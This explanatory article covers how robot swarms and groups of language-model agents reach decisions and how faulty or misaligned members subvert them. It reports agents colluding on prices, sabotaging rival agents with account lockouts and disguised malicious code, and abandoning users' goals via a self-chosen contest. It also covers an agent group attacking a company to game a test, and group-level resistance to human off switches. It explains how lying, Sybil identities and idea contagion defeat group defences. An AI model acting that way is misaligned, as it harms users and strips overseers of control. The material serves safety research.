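Five stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones are enough to keep 42 per cent of visible choices on the worse option, and 12 are enough to eliminate the better one. More careful testing raises the number needed to eliminate the better option, but even if agents always adopted an option after a good test and never after a bad one, 30 stubborn agents per 100 ordinary ones would be enough.

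An attacker can combine the two methods by using an agent that keeps advertising a bad option as good, whatever the tests show.

### Stubborn minorities among 100 robots

Cross-inhibition gives a group some protection against stubborn members. *Cross-inhibition leads to group consensus despite the presence of strongly opinionated minorities* (Reina, Zakir and colleagues, 2022) compared two rules on a swarm of 100 Kilobots, simple robots that exchange infrared messages over about 10 centimetres. Under the *voter model*, a robot that hears from a supporter of the other option switches to that option at once, whereas under cross-inhibition it only becomes undecided. The two options were equally good, and both the swarm and its stubborn members started evenly divided between them.

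| Stubborn robots | Rule | What happened in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Voter model | Undecided most of the time |
| 20 | Voter model | No agreement |
| 20 | Cross-inhibition | Quick and lasting agreement |
| 30 | Cross-inhibition | Large majorities that changed sides more than once |

The undecided step helps because a message from a stubborn robot makes a supporter of the other option undecided instead of converting it. With 20 stubborn robots, the equations predict that 79 per cent of the swarm will back one option, 11 per cent the other and 10 per cent neither. An undecided robot is therefore about seven times as likely to hear next from the majority as from the minority, and hearing from the majority recruits it back. In the mean-field model, a large group can hold an agreement as long as stubborn agents make up less than 40 per cent of it.

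That limit applies to stubborn agents who are evenly divided and so partly cancel one another out. An attacker would put them all on one side. Solving Reina and colleagues' equations for that case gives much lower limits:

| Stubborn minority | Share of the group at which ordinary agents can no longer keep a majority against it |
|---|---|
| Evenly divided between two equally good options | 40% (for either option) |
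| All supporting one of two equally good options | 13% |
| All supporting an option half as good as the other | 30% |
| The same, but advertising it as strongly as the better option | 18% |

In the last two rows, ordinary agents signal in proportion to the quality of their option, as scout bees do. In the bottom row, the stubborn agents also advertise falsely, which cuts the minority an attacker needs from 30 to 18 per cent. False advertising is so effective because recruits in this model join an option before they judge it.

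The stability of cross-inhibition can also keep a group on the worse option for a very long time when the other is only 5 per cent better. A voter model with signals weighted by quality corrects such mistakes faster, but its majorities are slim and unstable. A moderate number of stubborn agents, evenly divided between the two options, makes the cross-inhibition group more accurate. They keep both options in circulation, much as exploration does, until no stable majority for the worse option remains.

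### Making false reports expensive

A group can guard against false reports, which stop signals don't detect, by comparing its members' reports and taking influence away from members whose reports don't fit the rest. Earlier simulations had suggested that this could work where existing methods might fail with even one faulty robot. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023), in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, tested it on up to 24 real robots, which had to estimate what share of a floor's tiles were white. The rules ran as a program on a *blockchain*, a record that every robot keeps a copy of and no single robot can alter.

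1. **Report.** Each robot wanders over the floor, notes the colour beneath it once a second and pays a deposit of 40 tokens to report its estimate.
2. **Compare.** When there are as many reports as robots, the program averages them. In later rounds it discards any report too far from the current average and calculates a new average from the rest.
3. **Pay.** Robots whose reports the program accepted get their deposits back, along with an equal share of the deposits that the others lost.

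If the program accepts 13 of 16 reports, the three rejected robots lose 40 tokens each and the other 13 gain about 9 each. Every robot also receives a basic income of 20 tokens, but only at blockchain blocks 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, so the payments become less frequent over time. With a new block every 15 seconds, each robot receives 12 payments in ten hours. A liar whose reports are always rejected could afford six reports in that time.

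The true share of white tiles was 25 per cent. When nine of the 24 robots always reported 0, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, whereas a plain average of honest and false reports would be about 9 points too low. Erratic robots did no more damage than those that always reported 0. In simulations with up to 120 robots, a quarter of which gave false reports, the median error stayed below 3 points. But swarms with false reporters took longer to agree, and the rule also reduced the rewards of some honest robots. In one run, two honest robots sent inaccurate estimates early on and earned far fewer tokens than the rest.

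Strobel and colleagues give the permitted distance from the average as 20 percentage points, but a later paper from the same laboratory gives it as 10, which fits the results better. With nine liars reporting 0 and 15 honest robots reporting about 25, the first average is 15.6. The liars' reports would fall within a 20-point limit in every round, but only the honest reports fall within a 10-point limit.

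The defence fails in this setting once about 40 per cent of the robots falsely report 0. If a share f of the robots does so, the first average is 25(1 − f), which is 25f points below the honest reports. Honest reports pass only if that gap is less than 10 points, so f must be below 0.4.

### What the token defence needs

Such a defence needs a quality that every agent can measure and on which honest agents roughly agree. The share of white tiles on the floor meets this condition, but the quality of a research plan may not, because two honest reviewers may differ widely. The defence also has to suit the task. Zhao, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) point out that researchers had tailored earlier versions to one task and environment, and they propose a general framework that users can adapt.

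Robots must also be prevented from creating extra identities, which is called a *Sybil attack*. Three liars among 24 robots do little harm, but if each could pose as five robots, they would hold 15 of 36 identities, or 42 per cent, which is enough to defeat the rule. Strobel and colleagues avoided this by fixing the list of members at the start. *Swarm Oracle* (2025) instead weights each vote by the tokens the robot has deposited, so splitting tokens among several identities adds no weight. It guarantees a safe decision as long as adversaries hold no more than a third of the tokens.

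Robots can also misreport while staying just inside the limit. In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated robots that reported 9 points below the current average, with a little noise to hide the pattern. If these robots make up a share f of the group, the average settles about 9f/(1 − f) points too low. When they are a quarter of the group, the error is only 3 points, but they keep their deposits and can continue indefinitely. If they outnumber the honest robots by more than about 10 to 9, the honest reports fall outside the limit and the program starts rejecting those instead.

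Zakir and colleagues studied swarms that robots can join at any time, where liars might become that numerous. The robots vote on which members to expel. Each robot uses its own private test to decide which others to list, so a liar can't read the rule and stay just within it. A robot must leave if at least half of the submitted lists name it. Newcomers must supply a number of acceptable estimates before they can vote.

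In one set of simulations, a swarm began with 12 honest robots, and two liars arrived whenever it expelled a robot. When newcomers had to supply ten estimates before they could vote, liars at one point made up as much as 80 per cent of the swarm, but their share fell below a third by the end. When one estimate was enough, liars gained the vote early and expelled honest robots, and their share stayed high. No new liars arrived in the last 15 minutes of each run, which made recovery easier. These results come from ten simulated runs under each rule.

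Comparing reports also risks excluding honest agents, and the risk grows the more they disagree with one another. In Zakir and colleagues' study, the floor's white tiles were clustered in two corners, so honest robots saw different things and the swarm expelled some of them by mistake. A language-model agent that alone holds the decisive facts would look like an outlier too. A group that excludes members for disagreeing will catch more liars but do worse on hidden-profile tasks.

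### One lying scout among four

Language-model agents usually have no token system, so each has to decide for itself whom to believe. Anthropic tested this in August 2026. In each episode, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions about a world it could not observe, such as which of two routes to take. It relied on four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate about things that mattered to the decision. Nobody told the agent that a source might be unreliable.

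The scouts' reports overlapped, so a careful listener could find the liar by comparing them. If one scout puts a journey at 20 minutes and another at 45, a third report of 21 minutes suggests that the second scout is wrong. Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies, one that averaged all the reports and one that ignored a scout as soon as two others had contradicted it.

As the liar lied more often, agents using older models did worse, and Sonnet models fell to about 62 per cent accuracy on the route decisions. Claude Mythos 5 stayed near 85 per cent. In general, newer models came closer to the policy that learns who lies, and the models ranked in the same order in all four scenarios.

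The improvement is real, but the test is fairly easy for the listener because three of the four sources are honest and the only liar does not adapt. If two liars gave the same false report, the policy of siding with two scouts against one could exclude an honest scout.

### Ideas that recruit their own carriers

All the limits above assume that the number of faulty agents is fixed, or that they arrive at a known rate. Among language-model agents, a faulty member may be able to make others faulty. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that cause an agent that adopts them to pass them on. They used a language model to write and refine messages carrying these ideas, and kept the ones that spread best.

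In one experiment, an agent carrying an idea joined five agents working on a software project and could influence them only by sending messages. The ideas tested included mostly harmless ones, such as a devotion to whales, and harmful ones, such as the belief that AI systems should dominate people. Harmless ideas generally spread more easily. The belief in AI dominance took hold among agents using Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those using Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. When the carrier could reach only one other agent, its idea seldom spread beyond that agent.

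A second experiment tracked ideas along a chain of agents that met in pairs and kept their files, but not their conversation memory, between meetings. If each agent carrying an idea converts a share p of the agents it meets, the idea keeps spreading as long as each carrier meets more than 1/p new agents. Carriers that had saved the idea in their own standing instructions converted 55 per cent of the agents they met, so two meetings each would have been enough to keep it spreading. Those that had saved it in another file converted 17 per cent and would have needed six meetings each.

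The ideas often changed as they spread. A claim about the importance of American technology turned into a remark about the type of computer the agents ran on, but the agents kept passing it on. An observer who tracked only the original claim would have thought the spread had stopped.

Papadopoulos and colleagues found the risk easy to reduce for now. A short warning in an agent's instructions made it nearly immune, even to messages refined to overcome the warning, and some warned agents persuaded agents carrying the idea to delete it. Agents with a task to do were also less likely to spread an idea, mostly because they were distracted. Messages alone failed to spread on a simulated social network, and the researchers found no sign of a very successful case on Moltbook, a real network for AI agents, despite several attempts.

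The results don't show that more capable models are safe. GPT-5.4 resisted the harmful belief in the software team. In the chain, however, it was about as likely as the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to adopt an idea that called for a specific action. The messages were also tuned mainly to two models, and a more determined attacker might write more effective ones.

A warning helps only if an agent can recognise what it should reject. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a bias that no message mentions. They gave the first agent in a chain of six a preference for an apparently meaningless number, which the underlying model associated with a particular animal. The agents then talked in turn, and the researchers asked each for its favourite animal. They compared the answers with those of agents that had discussed randomly chosen numbers.

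For lions, the hidden association made the first agent about 20 times as likely to name the animal, the third agent 5 times as likely and the last agent twice as likely. The effect was still statistically significant in the last agent for three of the ten animals tested. Filtering for suspicious content would not have caught it, because the messages contained nothing about animals.

The evidence that such a bias makes agents less truthful is much weaker. On a test of common misconceptions, agents in a chain of three scored between 70 and 75 per cent after talking, compared with 79 per cent for an agent that had not talked to the others. Most of that drop came from the conversation itself. The third agent scored only 0.4 percentage points lower with numbers chosen to reduce truthfulness than with numbers chosen to increase it. Weckbecker and colleagues used small open-weight models. The associations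 are specific to each model, so a team that mixes models should be harder to bias in this way.

Agents can also fail together without communicating. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, points out that many copies of a model may share an environment, such as a company's codebase, and that something in it could change the behaviour of all of them at once. Every defence based on comparing reports would then fail, because such defences rely on an honest majority. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group with agents that use a different model, ideally one from another family.

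### Agents that are honest until it matters

The faulty agents in these experiments start misbehaving almost immediately. A capable misaligned agent might instead report honestly for months, gain the group's trust and lie only when lying would achieve something.

Zakir and colleagues discuss the possibility that a robot will report honestly at first and falsely later. They suggest judging each robot on its whole history, or letting its reputation fade so that it has to keep behaving well to be trusted. They did not test either idea against robots that change in this way. A long history may even protect such a robot, since one with 99 honest reports and one false one still has a 99 per cent record. A fading reputation also can't predict what a robot will do later.

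The token system has some protection against a robot that saves tokens and then starts lying, because the program compares every report with the others, whoever sent it. In a ten-hour run with 24 robots, six of them liars, the honest robots would end up with about 320 tokens each if they had collected the liars' deposits as well as their own income. An honest robot that then started lying could pay for eight reports, but the program would still reject any that were far from the average. This works because the swarm measures the same floor repeatedly and no single report determines the result.

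Many of the decisions people may want to give to language-model agents are one-off. For example, a group might have to decide whether a program is safe to release, relying on the one agent that examined a crucial part. That agent's good record on earlier reviews is weak evidence that its report is true. Even an agent that lies at random one time in ten has a 31 per cent chance of telling the truth in 11 reports running, and one that waits until its twelfth report to lie will always have a perfect record before then. A deposit doesn't solve the problem either, because it deters a lie only if the agent would lose more than it stands to gain.

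The group can still have a second agent examine the same part, regardless of the first agent's record. But the second agent must be able to measure what the first one measured, and if both are copies of the same model, they may lie at the same time.

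## Why safe members need not make a safe or stoppable group

A group can do harm even when none of its members is faulty. De Marzo and colleagues found that copies of one model can settle on an opinion that each of them disfavours, because they follow the majority. Groups can also go wrong when their members divide up a task, compete with one another or expect one another to act without permission.

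### What a team will do that one agent refuses

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks in which business success conflicted with ethics. Ten were requests to a consultancy, based on conduct that US federal agencies had alleged to be unlawful. The other two were software projects. One was to recommend news articles, where false stories attracted more views. The other was to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, where treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

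The consultancy's agents had roles such as research director or web search intern, and emailed one another until one wrote the proposal. A single agent using the same model received the same request, a list of the roles, and an instruction to simulate a discussion among them. A language model then graded each proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on how well it fitted the published principles Anthropic trains Claude models to follow.

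In one task, a bank wanted to raise its lending profits by 25 per cent. It noted that its most profitable customers were often poorer households and minority communities that refinanced their loans or paid late fees. A single agent refused to target these customers and suggested fairer products, scoring 7 for ethics and 2 for business. A team of agents proposed seeking customers in areas with household incomes below $45,000 and keeping records to defend the practice to regulators. It scored 2.5 for ethics and 5.5 for business.

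With Claude Opus 4.1, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on ethics than teams across the consultancy tasks. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal counts as perfectly ethical, but this explains only about 22 per cent of the gap. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the teams' proposals less ethical, by 0.38 to 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The main cause seems to be that the task was divided among agents. In the transcripts, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did their part without considering the whole task. Some of these narrower agents ignored the objectors and then left them out of later emails, so the agent writing the proposal heard mostly from those willing to help. Agents that refused to take part lost their influence and did not stop the others.

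Review by other agents did not reliably help either. In one run of the news project, a coder agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation. The reviewing agent had written a more balanced method itself, but approved the strategy anyway.

People can exploit the same weakness. Anderson describes a hacking group that split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks for separate copies of Claude.

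Shen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how much higher teams scored than single agents on business and how much lower they scored on ethics, with all scores converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Business lead, Opus 4.1 | Business lead, Opus 4.5 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.1 | Ethics gap, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
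| Sepsis treatment | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendation | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Better training of individual agents can therefore carry over to teams, but it did not do so on the news task. Where the ethics gap closed, the business lead also disappeared, as one would expect if the older teams had succeeded largely by accepting more harm. The experiment provides little evidence about tasks in which the two goals don't conflict.

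The gap also depends on the model's developer. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two GPT models. Single agents using GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, and teams using GPT-5 mini often failed to send emails in the right format.

### Sellers that match prices

Agents can also harm outsiders by following their instructions exactly. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell the same product over several rounds. Each agent bought it at a wholesale price of 10 and had to maximise its own profit.

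Customers in such a game buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down towards the unit cost of 10. Suppose three sellers charge 15 and share 120 customers. Each earns 200 a round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes all the customers and earns about 599 that round, but if the others respond by selling at cost, nobody earns anything after that. A seller then earns more by staying at 15 if the game lasts at least three rounds. With eight sellers, the game must last at least eight rounds.

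When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading the public listings. The listings worked as a shared trace, like an ant trail, and sellers had to post them to do business.

The matching prices are weaker evidence of collusion than the explicit agreement. Competing sellers also end up charging the same price, close to cost, and copies of one model may choose the same number without colluding. Anthropic calls the behaviour collusion but does not report how far above 10 the prices stayed. Testing a single agent could not have revealed either result, because both require more than one seller.

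### Why one agent may accept an off switch

People could tolerate some bad group decisions if they could stop the group in time. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) analyses when a single agent is corrigible. The agent aims to benefit a human but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or switch the agent off.

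Suppose the agent thinks an action has a 70 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 30 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human always judges correctly, waiting for the human's decision is worth 7 on average, because the human will block the action when it is harmful. The agent therefore has a reason not to disable its off switch.

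The agent has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If the human chooses wrongly 30 per cent of the time, waiting is worth only 4, the same as acting. An agent that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting and may lose if the human wrongly refuses. Sometimes an agent is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off.

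### Two agents that would each wait alone

In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) asked whether agents that are corrigible on their own remain corrigible together. An early version of the paper describes a hypothetical case in which two rival countries' AI agents both detect a threat to undersea cables. The agents choose at the same time whether to act, wait for human approval or switch themselves off. Each cell of the table gives the payoff to the agent choosing the row, followed by the payoff to the other agent.

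| | Other acts | Other waits | Other is off |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **Wait** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **Switch off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the other agent is off, an agent earns 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so each agent is corrigible alone. If the other agent waits, waiting is still better, earning 6 rather than 4. But if the other agent acts, it secures its own country's cables, and the first agent earns 2 by waiting and 3 by acting.

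The game therefore has two *Nash equilibria*, which are combinations of choices from which no agent can gain by changing only its own choice. In one, both agents wait and get 6. In the other, both act and get 3. Both agents would do better in the first, but when both are acting, neither gains by being the only one to wait.

### What the result depends on

Agrawal and colleagues call a group corrigible only if, in every equilibrium, its agents would be at least as well off waiting. The group in the table fails this test because it has one bad equilibrium, even though it also has a better one. The table alone gives no reason to expect the group to end up in the bad one.

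Which equilibrium the agents reach depends on what they believe about each other. Let p be the probability that the other agent acts, and suppose that otherwise it waits. Then

value of waiting = 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p

value of acting = 3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − p.

Waiting is better as long as p is below two-thirds, so an agent that thinks its rival is as likely to act as to wait should wait. Agrawal and colleagues get the bad outcome by assuming that each developer expects the worst of its adversary. That assumption is plausible between hostile countries, but less so between two agents that work for the same company.

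The same threshold would apply in a large population whose members met in random pairs and kept switching to the better choice. If more than two-thirds of them acted without permission at the start, the rest would eventually do the same, but if fewer did, they would all end up waiting.

In the published version, Agrawal and colleagues replaced this table with an example in which acting is the only stable outcome. Two agents each control an advertising campaign, and one manager can stop either. Each agent expects its own campaign to gain 0.48 and the other's to lose 0.48. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, so the combined result is a weighted average of the two. The manager knows the true values but often errs, approving a campaign worth 1 only 73 per cent of the time.

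An agent acting alone slightly prefers waiting to launching, with expected payoffs of 0.49 and 0.48. If both agents wait, the first expects 0.39 and the second 0.40. But the first can raise its expected payoff to 0.41 by launching at once while the second waits, because the manager can then no longer choose to run only the second agent's campaign. Once the first launches, the second expects 0.10 from launching and 0.03 from waiting, so it launches too. The first then expects −0.10 and the second 0.10, far less than if both had waited.

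This example works without mutual suspicion, but it depends on very small margins. Each agent must also know that the other disagrees about both campaigns and learn nothing from the disagreement.

The advertising problem also depends on the manager making mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the agents know every value and the human always chooses the best option, waiting is never worse than acting or switching off. This also holds when the agents are uncertain, because getting the best option every time is, on average, at least as good as getting the same option every time. Better human decisions would therefore solve the advertising problem, but not the conflict between the two countries, whose governments want different things.

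Corrigibility also carries over to the group if the values of the agents' actions add up. The other agent's contribution is then the same whatever the first agent does, so it doesn't affect the first agent's choice. This holds for any number of agents, but a small departure from additivity can break it. With the paper's settings, an agent waits as long as it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. An agent that expects 0.4 would wait if it were alone. If acting together adds 0.15, the total is 0.55, so the agent will act whenever it expects the other to.

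Agrawal and colleagues conclude that the safe case is the exception. However, an agent that expects 0.3 would still wait with the bonus added, so the bonus is less likely to change the behaviour of agents that strongly prefer waiting. Uncertainty strengthens that preference, because the limit grows with the variance of the agent's belief. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) likewise show that suitable uncertainty can make agents corrigible in particular multi-agent games.

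The model also leaves out communication. If one country's agent could show that it had committed to waiting, the other would do best to wait too.

### Agents with conflicting instructions

An Anthropic experiment put real language-model agents in a similar position. Three copies of one model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew about the others at first. A copy that stopped to ask a human risked losing its work to the other two.

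With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled one another's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 ended by force or did not settle within four hours. With Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 runs ended in a truce, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Agents can therefore reach a truce even when their instructions conflict.

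Agents can reach a truce without returning control to people. In many of the successful runs, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked a human to step in. But in several runs with Mythos 5, they held a contest to see which language made the program perform best, and the losers gave up on what their users had asked for. The agents chose the measure themselves, and one had looked for a measure that seemed neutral but would favour its own language.

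### Whether rogue groups become more ambitious

Anderson argues that groups of misaligned agents will tend to have more ambitious goals than the agents that form them. The core of the argument loosely follows Hu and Mallen's post on the risk of an AI takeover through groups of agents. An ambitious goal requires more computing power, skill and access, so an agent with one is more likely to need help and to recruit others. Within a group, an agent that acquires a more ambitious goal has more reason to spread it. When developers shut groups down, the more persistent and secretive ones survive.

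The July 2026 incident gives this argument limited support. The agents did seek help after getting stuck, but many were stuck because their tasks were impossible, however modest the goal. Anderson acknowledges that the group kept to its narrow aim of passing a test. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether it would have done worse things in other circumstances. Anderson expects that more capable agents will get stuck mainly on ambitious goals, but any agent can get stuck on a badly designed task.

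The group attacked another company to learn how a test worked, so its methods were much more ambitious than its aim. A group can therefore become dangerous without any change in its goals. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, an August 2026 forum post, suggests why a group's methods might become more ambitious. Agents with different goals will cooperate on steps that are useful to all of them, and the larger and more varied the group, the more general those steps must be. Examples include gaining better communication and administrator passwords, which agents can share without using them up.

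The July agents acquired both, but they mostly had the same goal, so they are a poor test of what a varied group would do. The post's author also doubts the strong form of the idea, and a commenter suggests that agents that opposed such a drift could cooperate to prevent it.

A group drifts towards ambitious goals only if they spread faster than modest ones. Suppose 1 per cent of agents hold an ambitious goal, the rest hold a modest one, and the ambitious goal's share grows 20 per cent faster per round. The ambitious goal would reach half the group in about 25 rounds. If it spread more slowly than the modest goal, it would die out.

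Nobody has measured this difference directly, but in experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues, harmful ideas generally spread less well than harmless ones. The messages that spread best also came to share themes such as consciousness, persistence and science fiction, largely regardless of the idea they carried, so their success may have had little to do with how ambitious the idea was.

*Interactive Alignment* (2026), which applies evolutionary game theory to AI agents, treats the July incident as strong evidence that ideas evolve within such groups. Agents did pass on their methods and beliefs, including the founder's mistaken belief about the scoring. But inheritance makes goals more ambitious only if the more ambitious versions outcompete the others, and in July they did not.

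The evidence for survival of the most persistent groups is also weak. Anderson cites the message board that appeared after OpenAI cleared an earlier one, but the later agents seem to have reinvented it. He also suggests that accounts of such incidents could enter training data and make later models more likely to form groups, though he expects the effect to be small.

A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread of misaligned values*, another forum post, offers a partial reply, expecting selection among agents in use to be "less intense and more benign" than selection in training. Researchers could help settle the matter by giving agents goals that differ in ambition but are equally hard to reach alone, then counting how many others each agent recruits.

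## Steering a group through its rules, its connections and a few members

People who run a group of agents can change the rules its members follow, the links between them, the members themselves or the measure they are trying to raise. None of these changes fully controls the outcome. In *Control of Complex Social Systems via Committed Minorities and Opinion Broadcast*, Raineri, Ye and Zino (2026) follow engineers in using the word "control", but explain that with human populations it means influencing and steering. The same is true of most groups of agents, where an intervention makes some outcomes more likely, but misaligned members may be able to resist or exploit it.

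### Why speed helps good and bad options alike

Suppose 1 per cent of a group has adopted a new method, and the ratio of users to non-users doubles at regular intervals as users recruit others. The method may be a real improvement or a trick that raises the score just as much. The agents can't tell which, so either would spread at the same speed. If it is a trick, somebody exposes it after ten hours.

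| Ratio doubles every | Time for a real improvement to reach 90% of the group | Share using a trick when it is exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 hours | 91% |
| 2 hours | 20 hours | 24% |
| 4 hours | 39 hours | 5% |

Slower recruitment limits the damage from the trick, but the group then waits up to four times as long for a real improvement. An operator can't avoid this trade-off by changing only the speed of agreement. The intervention has to treat good and bad options differently, which requires some evidence of which are which.

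### Changing the rules

**Exploration.** A higher exploration rate can free a group that is stuck. In De Marzo and colleagues' model, a group can stay with option B although its members prefer A. If a share μ of choices is random, the equation for A's lead becomes

m = (1 − μ) tanh(β(m + h)).

With the majority force β at 2 and the bias h at 0.2, as before, the state in which B leads disappears once μ reaches about 10 per cent. The group then moves to A by itself. However, about 6 per cent of agents are then on B at any time, compared with 1 per cent without exploration.

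Exploration returns the group to what its members prefer, which may not be what people want. If an operator had persuaded the agents to settle on B because A was harmful, the same 10 per cent would move them back to A.

An operator can require an agent to see an option pass several tests before recruiting others to it. In the example used earlier, the better option passes 80 per cent of tests and the worse one 50 per cent. If one pass is enough, agents that try the better option are 1.6 times as likely to start recruiting as those that try the worse one. If three passes in a row are needed, they are about four times as likely, because the better option passes all three tests 51 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for the worse one. Requiring more passes slows recruitment to both options, but slows it more for the worse one.

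Adding tests has the opposite effect on a trick that passes every time, whose advantage over the better option grows from 1.25 times with one test to almost twice with three. Extra tests help only if they check something the trick does not exploit.

**Decay of old reports.** If endorsements lose half their weight each day, 100 of them count for about three after five days, so four new ones can outweigh them. A misaligned agent can avoid this decay by reposting an old claim. Measuring each claim's age from its last independent test would make that harder.

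**Inhibition.** Stop signals can prevent a mistake, but they also give every member a way to obstruct the group. Suppose each of 50 agents independently and wrongly objects to 1 per cent of sound proposals. If one objection is enough to block a proposal, the group will lose 39 per cent of its sound proposals. If two are needed, it will lose 9 per cent. A lone saboteur can block every proposal under the first rule. The second rule stops it from blocking any by itself, but also overrides a lone agent that has noticed a real danger.

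**Quorum.** A group can require an option to keep enough support for a set time before adopting it. *Bio-inspired decision making in robot swarms under biases* describes trials with 50 Kilobots that ended early only if 70 per cent of the robots backed one option for a full minute. Such a rule filters out brief surges. It doesn't stop misaligned agents that keep supporting their option or create extra identities, so requiring enough independent tests to favour an option would be safer than counting its supporters.

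### Changing the connections

Cutting links between members can help a group switch to a better option when conditions change. *When less is more* (Talamali, Saha and Marshall, 2021) studied robots that used variants of the voter model to agree on the best option in a changing environment. Swarms with fewer links per robot adapted better, both in simulations and in experiments with 50 Kilobots.

The researchers explained in The Next Web (2021) that a population can keep outdated beliefs when news of a better option reaches everyone at once. A likely reason is that a robot that finds a better option is at first the only one supporting it. If it can hear the whole swarm, it soon hears a supporter of the old option and switches back. With few neighbours, it may support the new option long enough to pass it on.

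Mason and Watts's players did better in networks that spread information faster, but they were looking for a peak that stayed in one place. Talamali and colleagues' robots had to abandon an option the swarm had already chosen. Fast networks may therefore suit a single search, while sparse ones may suit a group that has to keep up with changes.

Sparse links also slow the spread of warnings and make it easier to take control of part of a group. If agents follow the majority of their contacts, two colluding agents can control an agent with three contacts, but it takes 25 to control an agent with 49.

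An operator can instead have agents give their first answer before they see anyone else's. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend this method, called blind voting, in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by the research organisation Gradient Institute. Blind voting prevents agents from copying the first speaker, but it can't remove a bias they all share.

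### Changing the size and mix of the group

Large groups can be slow to correct themselves. In *Self-Organized Discrimination of Resources*, ten robots gathered at the only resource in an arena. After five minutes, the researchers added a better one, and the group moved to it. In simulations, the time the group took to switch grew exponentially with the number of robots. Splitting a large group into small teams that compare results later may make it easier to redirect, but a few misaligned agents could more easily take over a small team.

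Mixing models reduces shared errors less than it would if the models erred independently. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If a question had three equally likely wrong answers, independent errors would match only a third of the time. Mixing still helps against a flaw specific to one model, but each added model may bring new flaws.

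Operators can also limit what each member can do. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* proposes building systems from agents with deliberately narrow abilities and permissions. For example, no single agent should have all three of these abilities: reading private data, reading untrusted web pages and sending messages to outsiders. The paper also proposes limiting the coordinator, because one with unrestricted access would bring back the dangers of a single powerful agent.

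Limiting what each agent does should contain some failures, but in Shen and colleagues' consultancies, the agents with narrow jobs overlooked the ethics of the whole task. A system of limited agents therefore needs an agent or a person responsible for judging the final result.

### Leading with a few informed members

A few members can lead a group that has no firm view. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated groups such as shoals of fish. Some members knew where to go, and the rest only stayed near their neighbours and matched their direction. An informed member's heading was

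social direction + ω × preferred direction,

where ω is the weight it gives to its own goal. If its neighbours pull it east and its goal lies north, it aims 27 degrees north of east when ω is 0.5 and 45 degrees when ω is 1. The members sent no signals and did not know which of the others were informed.

Larger groups needed a smaller share of informed members to reach a given accuracy. With five informed members in a group of 50, raising ω made the group more accurate but also more likely to split up. Raising ω made much less difference with one informed member or with ten. When two informed factions preferred very different directions, the group tended to follow the larger one, even when it had six members against five.

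It takes far more agents to overturn a decision than to lead an undecided group. In the earlier example from De Marzo and colleagues' model, it took about 20 stubborn agents to tip 50 ordinary ones away from their preferred option. The uninformed fish have no preference to overcome, whereas those 50 agents reinforce one another's support for the option they already prefer. Operators who want to lead a group with a few members should therefore add those members before the group settles on an option.

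Misaligned agents can use the same method, since members follow their leaders without knowing who the leaders are. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) presents simulations in which language-model agents systematically steer a population's beliefs, and warns that such agents could covertly join human discussions.

Marking the leaders creates a different weakness. *Controlling Robot Swarm Aggregation through a Minority of Informed Robots* (2022) describes an earlier design in which ordinary robots decided whether to stay at a site based on signals from informed robots there. This could delay gathering and made the swarm less robust to losing informed robots. A simpler design, in which all robots behaved and communicated alike, worked equally well. Marking leaders also creates a security risk, since an impostor could imitate their signal.

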